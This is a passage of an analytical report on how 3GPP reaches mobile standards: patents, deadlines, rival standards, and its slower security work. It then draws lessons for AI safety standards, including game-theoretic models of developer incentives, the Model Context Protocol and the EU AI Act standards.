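For each mobile generation, the ITU sets a deadline for organisations to propose technologies that meet its requirements. The deadline for 3G was June 1998. By then, Qualcomm was threatening to withhold its patents from the European proposal, and that October it told the ITU it would refuse licences for five proposals.

In early December 1998, the ITU gave the companies until the end of the year to settle. Otherwise, it would consider only proposals based on TDMA, an older method, and exclude most of the candidates. According to Hjelm, Qualcomm and Ericsson reached a deal on 25 March 1999, almost three months after the deadline.

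The companies agreed to support a single CDMA standard with three optional modes and to license their patents to each other. Ericsson also bought Qualcomm's network equipment business, a deal that was close to the side payment in the game and that a standards committee could not have arranged. In the same month, the ITU's radio group agreed on a flexible standard that allowed several methods, the only option that could get consensus. It approved the detailed specifications that November.

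The deadline probably pushed the companies towards a settlement, but they missed it, and the ITU did not carry out its threat. The ITU also made agreement easier by accepting more than one technology, but this left operators and manufacturers to decide which would dominate.

3GPP and its rivals had the same ITU calendar, so it gave 3GPP no advantage over them. Digital TV News' *With UMB Left Behind, LTE and WiMAX Battle for 4G Supremacy* (2008) reported that engineers were designing the next versions of both LTE and WiMAX to meet the speeds they expected the ITU to require.

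Deadlines for new generations also can't explain the timing of most releases, because a new generation comes only about once a decade. The long gaps before Releases 6 and 7 came after the first 3G deadline, which fits the idea that deadlines speed up the work. However, 3GPP also finished Releases 13 and 14 quickly, well before the first 5G release was due.

### How patents pay companies to contribute

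3GPP doesn't pay companies for the technology they contribute. Without some reward, a company might let others do the research and then use the results. Standard-essential patents provide that reward because their owners can charge royalties to companies that implement the standard.

Standards bodies ask owners of essential patents to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. 3GPP has no patent rules of its own, so members follow those of the standards body through which they joined. ETSI's policy, quoted by JD Supra, is meant to reduce the risk that companies invest in a standard and then find that an essential patent is unavailable.

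*Exploring the Complicated Relationship Between Patents and Standards* (2021) argues that a patent in a standard may earn less from each licensee but more in total. For example, a $2 fee on 100 million phones brings in $200 million, while a $6 fee on 10 million phones brings in $60 million. A company whose technology is left out of the standard may earn nothing from it.

Rysman and Simcoe (2008), in *Patents and the Performance of Voluntary Standard Setting Organizations*, tested whether standards make patented technology more important. They collected 724 US patents that companies had disclosed to four standards bodies, including the ITU and the IETF, and counted how often later patents cited them. These patents already received about twice as many citations as an average patent before disclosure, and their citations rose by a further 19 to 47 percent afterward.

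The first result suggests that standards bodies choose technology that is already important, and the second suggests that being linked to a standard makes it more important. The paper qualifies the second result because companies choose when to disclose a patent and disclosure itself brings publicity. None of the four bodies was 3GPP, and citations are only a rough guide to what a patent earns. Still, the increase in citations fits the idea that companies gain from getting their technology into a standard.

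Patents are one reason companies contribute, and Bar and Leiponen (2014) argue in *Committee Composition and Networking in Standard Setting* that another is to gain a better position in the network of cooperating firms. Leiponen (2008), in *Competing Through Cooperation*, followed companies in 3GPP over time and found that those that joined outside technical consortia went on to contribute more to new specifications. Leiponen also found that a company that had become central to 3GPP's committees could gain further influence through change requests. Joining a consortium may not have caused all of the increase in contributions, because ambitious companies may be more active in both consortia and 3GPP.

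#### What FRAND leaves unsettled

FRAND helps engineers agree quickly because it doesn't set a price. They can choose a technology once its patent owners promise a reasonable licence, and the companies negotiate the royalty elsewhere. This fails if the owner of an important patent won't make the promise. Under the ITU policy that Hjelm describes, the ITU can't issue a recommendation if a patent holder refuses to license, which is why Qualcomm's threat was serious.

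Arguments about price come later. Six companies, including Nokia and Ericsson, complained to the European Commission about Qualcomm's terms for its 3G patents, according to Geradin (2020). A declared essential patent has a 15.9 percent chance of ending up in court within 20 years, compared with 2.9 percent for similar patents, according to figures Bekkers presented. Essential patents are probably worth more, which would make them more likely to reach court under any rules. Most licensing deals don't involve a lawsuit, according to the EPO's *Standards and the European patent system*.

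*Licensing of Cellular Standards* (Caturla, 2023) credits the success of mobile standards to FRAND licensing. Such licensing very likely helped, but some standards bodies require free licences and still attract contributors. Companies need licences to build products that use a standard, but royalties are only one way to reward the people who write it.

#### Patents filed just before meetings

Royalties also give companies a reason to add technology that a standard doesn't need. Kang (2014), in *Patents in Standards and Innovation*, looked for signs of this in 77 meetings of 3GPP's main radio working group between 1999 and 2010. Kang matched the meeting dates with the filing dates of patents that companies later declared essential to 3G or 4G.

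| Period | Total weeks | Patents filed per week | Of these, by inventors at the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven days before a meeting | 77 | 6.8 | 4.2 |
| During a meeting | 51 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| All other times | 453 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

Twenty-eight percent of the patents were filed in the weeks before meetings, which made up 13 percent of the time. Kang also examined 14,524 US patents and applications by people who had attended the meetings. Companies declared essential almost 10 percent of those filed in the week before a meeting, compared with about 6 percent of those filed when no meeting was near.

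Some of this rush has an innocent explanation. 3GPP's documents are public, and in many countries an inventor who publishes an idea before filing for a patent can lose the right to one. An engineer with a good proposal would therefore file just before presenting it.

But the patents that attendees filed just before meetings received fewer citations than their other essential patents. Kang and Bekkers (2015), in *Just-in-time patents and the development of standards*, conclude that many companies file patents of low technical merit and then send the inventors to negotiate them into the standard. They warn that this may raise prices and make standards needlessly complicated.

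That conclusion is plausible but goes somewhat beyond the data. The late patents still received more citations than comparable patents that nobody had declared essential. A solution to a narrow problem that came up between meetings might be useful and still get few citations. The companies themselves declared the patents essential, so some probably weren't.

The study doesn't measure whether late patents slow 3GPP down. More proposals take up more meeting time, but the prospect of royalties also gives companies a reason to pay for engineers to attend. Manufacturers that had led the GSM market were especially likely to file late, while companies that mainly license technology were less likely to. Royalties may therefore not be the only motive, since manufacturers can also trade their patents for licences to other companies' patents.

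### 3GPP's rivals

#### 3GPP2

A separate partnership, 3GPP2, standardised CDMA2000, a 3G system descended from Qualcomm's technology, and planned Ultra Mobile Broadband (UMB) as its 4G successor. When Verizon chose 3GPP's LTE in 2007, no operator had committed to UMB. Other CDMA2000 operators in Australia, China, Japan and Korea also announced moves to 3GPP technologies, according to CircleID.

In November 2008, Qualcomm stopped developing UMB and switched to LTE. Zeman (2008) explains in *Qualcomm Gives Up On UMB, Switches to LTE* that the operators' choices had left Qualcomm with practically nobody to sell UMB to.

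LTE started with a much larger potential market than UMB. According to RF Globalnet (2008), networks in the GSM family had over 80 percent of the world's installed base stations, and most of their operators could be expected to move to LTE. A CDMA operator that joined them would get cheaper phones and wider roaming, and each operator that switched made the choice easier for the next. Because of these advantages, UMB could have lost to LTE even if it had been an excellent standard finished on time.

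#### WiMAX

WiMAX came from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also writes the Wi-Fi standards. Intel promoted it, and Sprint chose it for its American network. Network Computing's *Why Sprint's WiMAX Dump Was Inevitable* says WiMAX had a two-year head start on LTE.

WiMAX was ready before LTE but lost to it. Network Computing cites forecasts of 50 million WiMAX subscribers by 2015, less than 2 percent of the number expected for 3G. In 2010, Qualcomm argued that LTE would benefit from 3G's existing suppliers and customers, and that chips supporting both would let phones move between them. Qualcomm had a stake in this argument because it sold such chips, but operators' decisions fit it, since they passed over the earlier standard for one that extended their existing networks.

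#### Whether rivalry made 3GPP faster

Network Computing reports that companies threatened by WiMAX responded by improving 3G and accelerating LTE. 3GPP's dates are consistent with this. It finished Releases 8, 9 and 10 in an average of 13 months each, while WiMAX was still a serious competitor. Releases 11 to 19, most of which came after the threat had faded, averaged just over 19 months each.

Other explanations are possible. Operators also wanted LTE for their own customers, companies were sending more engineers to 3GPP, and later releases may have contained more work. CDMA2000 was already a rival in the early 2000s, when 3GPP was at its slowest, so competition did not guarantee speed. WiMAX may have been more alarming because it threatened to win the next generation of mobile networks before 3GPP finished its own standard.

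### A standard that stalled

In December 2002, the IEEE approved a project to standardise ultra-wideband, a short-range radio technology that could carry high-definition video between devices in a home. The members planned to submit the standard for approval by July 2005, but they spent three years divided between two designs.

Intel and the WiMedia Alliance supported one design for an ultra-wideband (UWB) standard, and the chip maker Freescale and its UWB Forum supported the other. The standards group's rules required 75 percent support, only slightly more than 3GPP's 71 percent, and RCR Wireless News' *Plans for UWB standard end in acrimony* (2006) reports that neither side reached that threshold. On 19 January 2006, 94.7 percent of the group voted to disband, according to Microwave Journal's *UWB standardization collapses, conflict moves to the market*.

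Heile (2006), the working group's chair, told the IEEE in *withdrawal of the 802.15.3a PAR* that the process was in "total deadlock". One camp would accept a joint proposal, but the other refused and had enough votes to block it, so the group left the two camps to compete in the market.

These companies also wanted their devices to work together and would have gained from economies of scale. But each side thought it could do well alone. Freescale's camp already had products on sale, and WiMedia's had several chip suppliers. WiMedia also had another standards body to turn to. eWeek describes WiMedia's approach to a European computer industry association in August 2005 as the first hint of the breakup.

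In the game, if each camp has an even chance of taking the whole market, worth 5, then fighting is worth 2.5 to each before costs, more than the 2 it would get by conceding. The camps could have shared the gains. Another company had offered a design that would support both technologies, but neither camp accepted it.

Ultra-wideband also had no large operators that could insist on a single design and no large base of existing products. Microwave Journal blames the failure on the two sides' interest in their patents. Another problem, according to Heile, was that regulators outside the United States had not settled how companies could use the technology. He said this had not influenced the decision, but thought it was probably too early for a standard. This uncertainty makes ultra-wideband harder to compare with 3GPP, because a standard for an uncertain market is worth less to everyone.

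At the same IEEE meeting in Hawaii, the group working on 802.11n, a faster version of Wi-Fi, unanimously agreed on a compromise draft, according to Network Computing's *UWB Derails But Wi-Fi Stays On Track* (2006). Both groups belonged to the IEEE, so its general procedures can't explain why one agreed and the other gave up. Wi-Fi was already in wide use, and a split would have put that market at risk.

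### What one success can show

The next table compares the four technologies. All were interoperability standards, and in each case companies had patents at stake.

| | LTE | WiMAX | Ultra-wideband | Wi-Fi 802.11n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large existing market to build on | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Support from large network operators | Most | A few | No | No |
| ITU deadlines | Yes | Yes | No | No |
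| Result | Agreed and dominated | Agreed but lost | No agreement | Agreed on a draft |

No row in the table distinguishes the three agreements from the one failure. Wi-Fi's engineers reached a compromise without ITU deadlines or pressure from network operators, and WiMAX's engineers agreed on a standard without a large existing market. These advantages can help, but no single one looks necessary for agreement. An existing market seems to have helped decide which 4G standard won.

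Companies seem to need a strong reason not to develop their own standards. The ultra-wideband camps lacked one because each thought it could win in the market. In mobile networks, economies of scale and the operators' buying power provide that reason. A promise to license essential patents also seems necessary if a patent owner could block the standard. High royalties, outside deadlines and competition from other standards bodies probably help without being necessary.

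These conclusions are tentative and come from a few cases, which are well known partly because they ended in clear victory or failure. Farrell and Simcoe compare several ways of reaching compatibility and write that economists have little systematic evidence on how well each one works.

It is hard to tell from 3GPP's history how much each of the five forces discussed here (scale, operators, spectrum, ITU deadlines and patents) matters, because most of them have been present since 3GPP began. Its pace still changed a great deal. Members already needed common equipment and owned valuable patents during the long wait for Release 6, so these incentives were not enough to produce a release every year or two. They explain why members want to agree much better than they explain when a release is finished.

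3GPP's rules may still have made a difference, particularly its fixed dates and its practice of moving late features to the next release. Measuring their effect would require cases with the same rules but weaker commercial incentives. 3GPP's work on security comes fairly close, because a network can carry calls and data even if its protection is poor.

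## Security standards within 3GPP as a test of weaker incentives

3GPP left a known privacy problem in mobile networks unfixed for about 18 years. Once it began working on the problem for 5G, it specified a remedy in under four years, about as long as it spends on other large features. Many operators still don't use that remedy.

3GPP's security group follows the same rules and calendar as the other working groups and relies on the same support team. But operators and manufacturers pay for protections that largely benefit phone users, who usually can't tell whether a network has them. If 3GPP's procedures were enough to make its work fast, its security work should be as fast as the rest.

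Members who want a release on time do have some reason to settle its security design. As Ngo and colleagues point out, engineers can't finish the core network protocols for 6G until the security group has agreed its part.

### Exposed subscriber identities

Every SIM card holds a permanent number that identifies the subscription. In 4G and earlier systems, a phone will send this number unencrypted when a network requests it, even before verifying that the network is genuine. Somebody with a fake base station can therefore collect the numbers of nearby phones and recognise the same phones later. *Protecting Subscriber Identifiers with Subscription Concealed Identifier (SUCI)* (Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that eavesdroppers can use the numbers to track people and that operators could lose their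 customers' trust. But a phone usually keeps working after it sends its number unencrypted, so its owner has no reason to complain.

The designers of 2G gave phones temporary identifiers so that phones would rarely need to send their permanent ones, but a fake base station could still request the permanent identifier. *Demystifying Privacy in 5G Stand Alone Networks* (Eleftherakis, Otim and colleagues, 2024) cites work on identity catching from as early as 2000 and 2001, soon after 3GPP completed its first 3G release. 3GPP then finished eleven more releases, including the first 4G release, without concealing the permanent identifier.

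3GPP specified concealment of subscribers' identity numbers in Release 15, the first 5G release. The phone uses a key from its home operator to encrypt the part of the number that identifies the subscriber, and only that operator can decrypt it. The encrypted version changes every time, so an eavesdropper can't use it to recognise the phone. *Security and Protocol Exploit Analysis of the 5G Specifications* described the method in September 2018, nine months before the release officially ended. If work on concealment began no earlier than the 5G radio study in 2015, it took less than four years.

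The long wait before that had some technical causes. Ericsson's *Designing 6G security* explains that releases within a generation often stay compatible with older equipment, which limits how much 3GPP can change. A new generation gives it more freedom. This could explain why 3GPP didn't act between the first 3G release and the first 4G release in 2009, but not why 4G left the problem unsolved for another ten years.

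Researchers had proposed remedies, but Eleftherakis and colleagues consider them impractical. Some replaced the permanent number with changing pseudonyms, but the SIM card and the network could get out of sync. Others needed large changes to how phones and networks authenticate each other. Police forces also use fake base stations to find people, so some governments may have been in no hurry for a remedy.

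### Compulsory to support, optional to use

3GPP requires 5G phones and network equipment to support concealing the subscriber's identity number, but operators decide whether to switch concealment on. If an operator hasn't put the necessary key on the SIM card, the phone uses a "null scheme", which sends the number in the new format but leaves it readable. One practical reason for allowing this, according to Huang in *Bye Bye IMSI Catchers*, is that concealment needs new SIM cards, and operators might not want to make all their 4G customers replace theirs.

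The compromise probably made agreement easier, because 3GPP could finish the release without any operator committing to the cost. But it allowed a long gap between the specification and any benefit to users. In 2021, advisers to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, recommended that American operators use concealment, with an exception for emergency calls from unknown devices.

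Researchers have since checked what operators do. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (*Measuring the Deployment of 5G Security Enhancement*, 2022) recorded the messages between a phone and the networks of three Chinese operators in Beijing. Lasierra, Garcia-Aviles and colleagues (*European 5G Security in the Wild*, 2023) did the same with two operators in six Spanish cities. Eleftherakis and colleagues tested private networks that one large operator ran in a Spanish city. Most recently, Lasierra, Garcia-Aviles and colleagues (*5G-Shark*, 2026) used their own fake base station to check six devices on the networks of three operators.

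| Published | Networks tested | Did they conceal the permanent number? |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Three commercial standalone networks | No |
| 2023 | Two operators' non-standalone networks | No |
| 2024 | Three private standalone networks | Yes |
| 2024 | One private non-standalone network | No |
| 2026 | Two commercial standalone networks | Yes, except for one phone with an old SIM card |
| 2026 | Three commercial non-standalone networks | No |

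The Chinese operators left the numbers readable even though they had the standalone 5G networks that concealment requires. The other networks without concealment were non-standalone, and the 4G core they rely on can't decrypt concealed numbers. As a result, many customers got 5G speeds without having their numbers concealed.

Non-standalone networks are still far more common. Analysys Mason's *The number of 5G SA launches reached record levels in 2025* lists 384 commercial launches of non-standalone 5G and 85 of standalone 5G by January 2026. These figures count launches, not customers, and some operators have launched both. An analyst quoted in TelecomTV's *5G SA growth one of ‘key dynamics’ in 2025* said the growth in standalone networks came a bit later than the industry had expected in 2018 and 2019.

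Slow investment in new core networks also delays commercial features, so this part of the delay isn't specific to privacy. Where operators have invested, recent results are fairly good. *Fact-Checking 5G Security*, by Lasierra, Ludant and colleagues, found near-complete compliance with 5G security standards in the North American networks studied, and lower compliance in Europe and China.

### Altered user data

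Encryption keeps outsiders from reading data, but doesn't always keep them from changing it. Integrity protection adds a check that lets the receiver detect changes. 4G networks apply this check to signalling, the messages that control the connection, but not to users' data. *Cellular, Wide-Area, and Non-Terrestrial IoT* (2021) describes how an attacker who doesn't know the encryption key could use this gap to tamper with internet address lookups, which could send a user to the wrong site.

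According to Nie and colleagues, 4G lacks this protection because engineers thought it would burden devices. This suggests that the engineers knew of the gap when they designed 4G, whose first release ended in 2009, and accepted the risk. Researchers published practical attacks in 2019 and 2020.

By then, 3GPP had added integrity protection for user data to 5G. As with concealment, phones and base stations must support it, but operators may leave it off. *5G System Security Analysis* (2021) notes that the check adds data to send, which may be unacceptable for some networks of simple devices with low data rates. Many apps also protect their own traffic, so operators may see little benefit in paying for a second layer.

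None of the three Chinese operators used integrity protection for user data, and two of them didn't encrypt it either. The two Spanish operators encrypted user data almost everywhere but didn't protect its integrity. These results are from 2022 and 2023, and operators may have changed their settings since.

All three Chinese operators did protect the integrity of signalling, which 3GPP requires. Nie and colleagues urge 3GPP to make concealment and integrity protection for user data compulsory too. The operators' compliance gives this proposal some support, but they also have more reason to protect signalling, because forged control messages can disrupt their networks. Signalling is also a small share of traffic, so checking it adds little overhead.

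### Security work that started early

3GPP sometimes acts on security without waiting for years. It is already preparing for quantum computers, which could one day break the public-key cryptography that mobile networks use, including the method that conceals 5G subscribers' identities. Attackers could store encrypted data now and decrypt it once such computers exist.

During Release 19, Nokia led an inventory of where 3GPP's specifications use cryptography, and the security group then approved a study of how to replace the vulnerable methods. An early draft of that study is dated August 2025 (3GPP, 2025). The draft 6G security study also includes a transition plan, according to Ngo and colleagues, and Ericsson expects the first 6G release to include the new methods. If it does, 3GPP will have specified a remedy before the threat is practical, whereas it took 18 years to respond to identity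 catching.

Several things make this case easier:

- NIST is choosing the algorithms and setting timelines, and the IETF is working on protocols that use them, so 3GPP can adopt much of the work.
- Regulators are paying attention. Friedman (2025), in *FCC security advisory group to consider post-quantum cryptography*, reported that the FCC's advisers would cover the subject in a report on 6G security.
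- Operators use public-key cryptography to protect connections inside their own networks, so they would be victims too.
- 6G is a new generation, so 3GPP can change the design without breaking existing equipment.

All of these reasons favoured an early start, so the case can't show which mattered most. It does show that 3GPP can act early on security when outside organisations set deadlines and its own members are at risk. However, only the specification work has started early, and operators could still be slow to use the specifications.

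3GPP also writes security assurance specifications, which set out how to test a type of network equipment. It has had one for 5G base stations since at least 2021. 3GPP's *Meeting Report for TSG SA WG3 meeting* (2025) lists work on several more, including ones for very small base stations and the gateways that secure their connections.

Buyers are probably a major reason for this work. An operator can't easily inspect all the equipment it buys, and common tests help it compare suppliers. They can also spare manufacturers a different set of tests for each customer, and a good result helps a manufacturer's reputation. Much of the benefit therefore goes to 3GPP's own members. The tests apply to products, so a base station can pass because it supports integrity protection even if the operator never turns that feature on.

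#### Limits on radio exposure

Bodies outside 3GPP set the limits on how much radio energy a phone may expose its user to. They include the FCC and the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection, an independent scientific organisation. Manufacturers have to meet national limits before they can sell a phone.

These limits are the closest thing mobile telephony has to a safety standard for the public, and the companies that had to follow them did not set them by consensus. 3GPP's record is therefore no evidence that an industry could agree quickly on such limits.

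### How much the incentives explain

The next table compares the two protections with non-standalone 5G, a feature that companies badly wanted.

| | Non-standalone 5G | Identity concealment | Integrity protection for user data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study begun or problem known | Study began in 2015 | Known by 2000 or 2001 | Probably known by 2009 |
| 3GPP specified it | March 2018 | 2018 to 2019 | 2018 to 2019 |
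| First use | 2019 | Documented in 2024 | None in tests published in 2022 and 2023 |

The starting points are not equivalent, because engineers may discuss a commercial idea for years before 3GPP studies it. Researchers first documented concealment in an operator's network in 2024, but some operators may have switched it on earlier. Even so, the timelines differ mainly in how long 3GPP waited before starting and how long operators waited afterwards. Weaker incentives seem to affect which problems 3GPP takes up and whether operators use the results more than how quickly engineers write a specification.

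Non-standalone 5G is a favourable example of how quickly operators adopt ordinary features. Standalone 5G also has commercial uses but has spread slowly, and operators have ignored most of the options that 3GPP standardised for moving from 4G to 5G. Some of the delay in adopting security features would therefore probably have occurred even if they had been as profitable as other features.

Security also has requirements and limits that many other features don't. Concealment needs new SIM cards, and integrity protection uses processing power and network capacity. A faster radio link helps a customer as soon as the phone and the network both support it, but a protection works only if attackers can't get around it. In the 2026 tests, Lasierra and colleagues found that a fake base station could push a phone from 5G down to 4G, where its permanent number was exposed again. As long as phones accept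 4G, an operator that pays for concealment gets only part of the benefit. Even a company that cared a great deal about privacy might therefore have put off the expense.

Temporary identifiers provide a better test, because changing them takes only a short message and no new SIM card. 3GPP requires 5G operators to issue a new one after a phone registers and again after it responds to an incoming call or message. All three Chinese operators did so after registration, but none did after an incoming message. Of the three private standalone networks in Spain, two followed the rule and one kept the same identifier for up to two days.

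Under 3GPP's specifications, new identifiers should also be unpredictable. In the 2026 tests, one operator's standalone network concealed permanent identifiers, but its temporary ones changed by so little each time that an observer could link 96 percent of a phone's consecutive registrations. On another operator's network, an observer could link only 7 percent, so unpredictable identifiers were feasible.

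High costs do not explain these failures well, and changing identifiers was mandatory for operators. Some of the failures may have been oversights. But a mistake that stopped phones from connecting would have brought complaints within hours, while a predictable identifier can go unnoticed until a researcher looks for it.

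## What AI developers gain and lose from common safety standards

An AI model works without safety tests, much as a phone works without concealing its identity number. AI developers therefore lack the main reason mobile companies have for following a common standard. Whether they have other reasons depends largely on how much of the harm from an accident they would bear themselves.

### When a measure mostly protects other people

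Suppose developers X and Y can each adopt a safety measure, such as an extra month of testing before they release a model. A developer that adopts it loses 3, but each adoption makes an accident less likely, which benefits each developer by 2 and the public by 10. Both developers benefit because an accident at either company could bring distrust and stricter rules for both. In each cell below, the first number is X's gain or loss and the second is Y's.

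| | Y adopts | Y doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| X adopts | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| X doesn't | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever Y does, X is better off by 1 if it skips the measure. Y is in the same position, so neither adopts it, although both would be better off if they both did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It differs from the mobile companies' coordination game because each developer gains by quietly breaking an agreement, whereas neither mobile company gains by abandoning a technology once both use it.

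If the measure saved each developer only 1, they would each lose 1 by adopting it together. They would then have no reason to agree on it, even though the public would still gain 10 from each adoption.

Suppose there are *n* developers, a safety measure costs each adopter *c*, and each adoption saves every developer *b*. A developer will adopt the measure alone only if *b* is greater than *c*. If *b* is less than *c* but *nb* is greater, the developers would gain from an enforced agreement to adopt it. If *nb* is less than *c*, a standards body that takes its requirements from developers has no reason to write the standard, however efficient its procedures are.

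### When each developer waits for the others

Some measures may benefit developers only if everyone adopts them. If one company's accident could lead governments to shut down the whole industry, a developer gains little from being careful while a careless competitor is still operating. Suppose preventing such an accident is worth 5 to each of two developers. The measure still costs each of them 3, and it works only if both adopt it.

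| | Y adopts | Y doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| X adopts | 2, 2 | −3, 0 |
| X doesn't | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

In this version, which economists call an assurance game, X wants to do whatever Y does. Once both have adopted the measure, neither gains by dropping it. But X will adopt it only if it thinks there is more than a 60 percent chance that Y will too. With four developers who decide independently, X would need to think that each of the other three had about an 84 percent chance of adopting it.

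A standards body could help AI developers a great deal by giving them a common measure and a way to check that others have adopted it. Checking matters more for AI safety than for mobile networks, because an incompatible phone soon fails to connect, while a developer could skip a safety test without anybody noticing until an accident. If developers face a prisoner's dilemma, the standard also needs a penalty for cheating or a reward for complying, because a developer that knows the others are complying still gains by cheating.

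Developers' public statements in 2026 fit the assurance game. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that in June, Anthropic suggested the world might benefit from slower AI development if competitors everywhere agreed to it and somebody could enforce the agreement. On 12 September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for industry-wide cooperation. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Each could in theory have slowed down at any time, but Huamani and Chan (2026) explain in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the proposals depended on mutual collaboration and, to some extent, on government.

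But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma could have made the same statements, since it would also prefer everyone adopting a measure to no one adopting it. The difference is whether a developer would keep its promise once the others had committed, and the statements are weak evidence of that. Anthropic's condition about enforcement suggests it didn't want to rely on promises alone.

People who work on standards disagree about how likely developers are to cheat. In the comments on *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety*, an essay about transformative AI, one of them expects leading developers to take part because they will be under more public scrutiny. Another commenter doubts that the success of web standards is relevant, because web protocols have had countless security flaws.

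The assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma probably both apply, but to different safety measures. Protecting a model from theft mainly benefits its owner, so developers have good reason to do much of it alone. Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon mostly protects the public, which is closer to the prisoner's dilemma. A slowdown may be closer to the assurance game for developers that fear a disaster, and to the prisoner's dilemma for those that mainly fear losing customers.

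### Who adopts and writes AI standards

For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi (2025) interviewed 50 experts about international AI standards. The interviewees included people who write standards in formal bodies such as ISO, people from competing organisations, and people in governments and companies who might use the standards. The case study was fairness in large language models, and they don't claim it represents every issue. Fairness is also harder to define across countries than many technical risks. For example, one interviewee said an American rule of thumb for detecting discrimination would be illegal to apply in Britain.

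Interviewees reported that few companies adopt international AI standards. One exception is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage their AI work, which some companies, including Anthropic, have begun to use. Industry groups and government institutes also publish guidance and tests that serve much the same purpose as standards, and companies feel overwhelmed by the choice.

Interviewees said that OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent from the formal standards bodies. These developers have no tradition of taking part, and their products work without the standards. But some older technology companies are very active and can place experts on several national committees at once. This gives them influence in ISO, where each country has one vote.

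Organisations with less money find it harder to take part. One interviewee contrasted company experts who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs over 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Efforts to include more people have also slowed the work, because participants who could attend only occasional meetings reopened questions that others had nearly settled.

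There is little public data on who writes or adopts these standards, so Roberts and Ziosi had to rely on insiders, some of whom work for the organisations being assessed. The report of OpenAI's absence is secondhand, and the company may have become more active since. Still, the pattern fits the prisoner's dilemma, since companies have less reason to send engineers to write a standard they don't need.

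#### Dividing the work

Roberts and Ziosi recommend that formal standards bodies focus on established problems and general procedures, while faster organisations write the detailed specifications. A formal standard might require a developer to evaluate its model for certain risks, and a group such as MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, could supply the tests. The group could then change the tests without new formal approval.

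Faster standards organisations could take over completely from formal bodies, as the IETF did with internet standards. But companies adopted internet standards because they needed their products to work together, whereas they usually need outside pressure to adopt safety standards. Formal bodies can help provide that pressure through their links to governments and certification schemes. These bodies could also use their faster procedures more often, but those procedures involve less scrutiny and would still be slow by the standards of AI development.

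The proposed division is sensible, but it leaves the most important disagreements to the detailed specifications. Developers can easily agree to "test for dangerous capabilities" and still disagree about which result should stop a release. MLCommons already has a formal link with ISO and IEC's AI committee, but the committee's relationship with government AI institutes appeared weak.

### The Model Context Protocol

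AI developers have agreed quickly on a standard that makes their products more useful. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, lets an AI system connect to outside tools and data, such as a company's files or calendar. Without a common protocol, the maker of each tool might have to build a separate connection for every AI system.

| Version | Months since previous version | Main additions |
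|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | – | First specification |
| March 2025 | 4 | Labels that describe how a tool behaves |
| June 2025 | 3 | Structured results from tools, new authorisation methods |
| November 2025 | 5 | Experimental support for long-running tasks |
| July 2026 | 8 | Simpler servers, official extensions, a policy for retiring old features |
| March 2027 (planned) | 8 | |

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) published five versions in 20 months. Less than a year after its launch, their *One Year of MCP* (2025) called it the de facto standard for connecting models to tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported over 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. Downloads overstate the number of users because automated systems download the same software repeatedly, but the growth still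 suggests wide adoption.

The gaps between versions of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) have grown as more people have come to depend on it. The July 2026 version was the largest revision since launch, according to *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification Release Candidate* (2026). In November 2026, the MCP project announced that it would release new versions every six months, at the end of March and September.

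The new schedule closely resembles 3GPP's. Planning for each version starts eight months before its release, so it overlaps with the last two months of work on the previous one. A proposal that isn't ready moves to a later version. New features must be final two and a half months before the release, and in the last month the maintainers accept only urgent fixes. They will not delay a release because a software kit is late.

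MCP is weaker evidence about consensus than about speed. Anthropic alone designed the protocol, which was already widely used when the company gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation in late 2025. A small group of core maintainers still decides which proposals to accept. MCP's early history therefore resembles that of Nvidia's CUDA more than the work of hundreds of companies in 3GPP.

MCP also has some safety features. A tool's maker can label it as read-only or able to destroy data, which could help an AI system decide when to ask its user for permission. But MCP's maintainers describe these labels as hints, and a tool with a wrong label can still work. Customers have a more direct interest in controlling access to their own data, and in 2026 MCP gained a stable extension that lets an organisation manage which tools its employees' AI systems can reach.

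### Standards for the EU AI Act

The European standards for high-risk AI have taken much longer. The EU's AI Act covers two groups of high-risk systems: those for sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, and AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices. Two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the harmonised standards for these systems. The dates below come mainly from the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

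| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final AI Act |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates its request and extends the deadline to August |
| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the new deadline |
| October 2025 | They adopt emergency measures to finish by the end of 2026 |
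| July 2026 | The EU postpones the duties for high-risk AI |
| October 2026 | The EU publishes the reference to the first harmonised standard |

The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. It arrived 41 months after the Commission's request, but for the first 14 months the committee worked without the final text of the law. The remaining 27 months, counted from the Act's publication, isn't unusually long for a formal standard. But the other standards were still unfinished.

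CEN and CENELEC took two unusual steps in October 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and they decided to skip the final vote on a standard if public consultation went well. Comments from that consultation would then wait for the next version. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members thought these measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

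The plan resembled 3GPP's habit of finishing a release and correcting it later, but the results have been modest so far. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* says that several standards are not due until April 2027. The Commission has been drafting guidelines that companies could use if the standards are late again.

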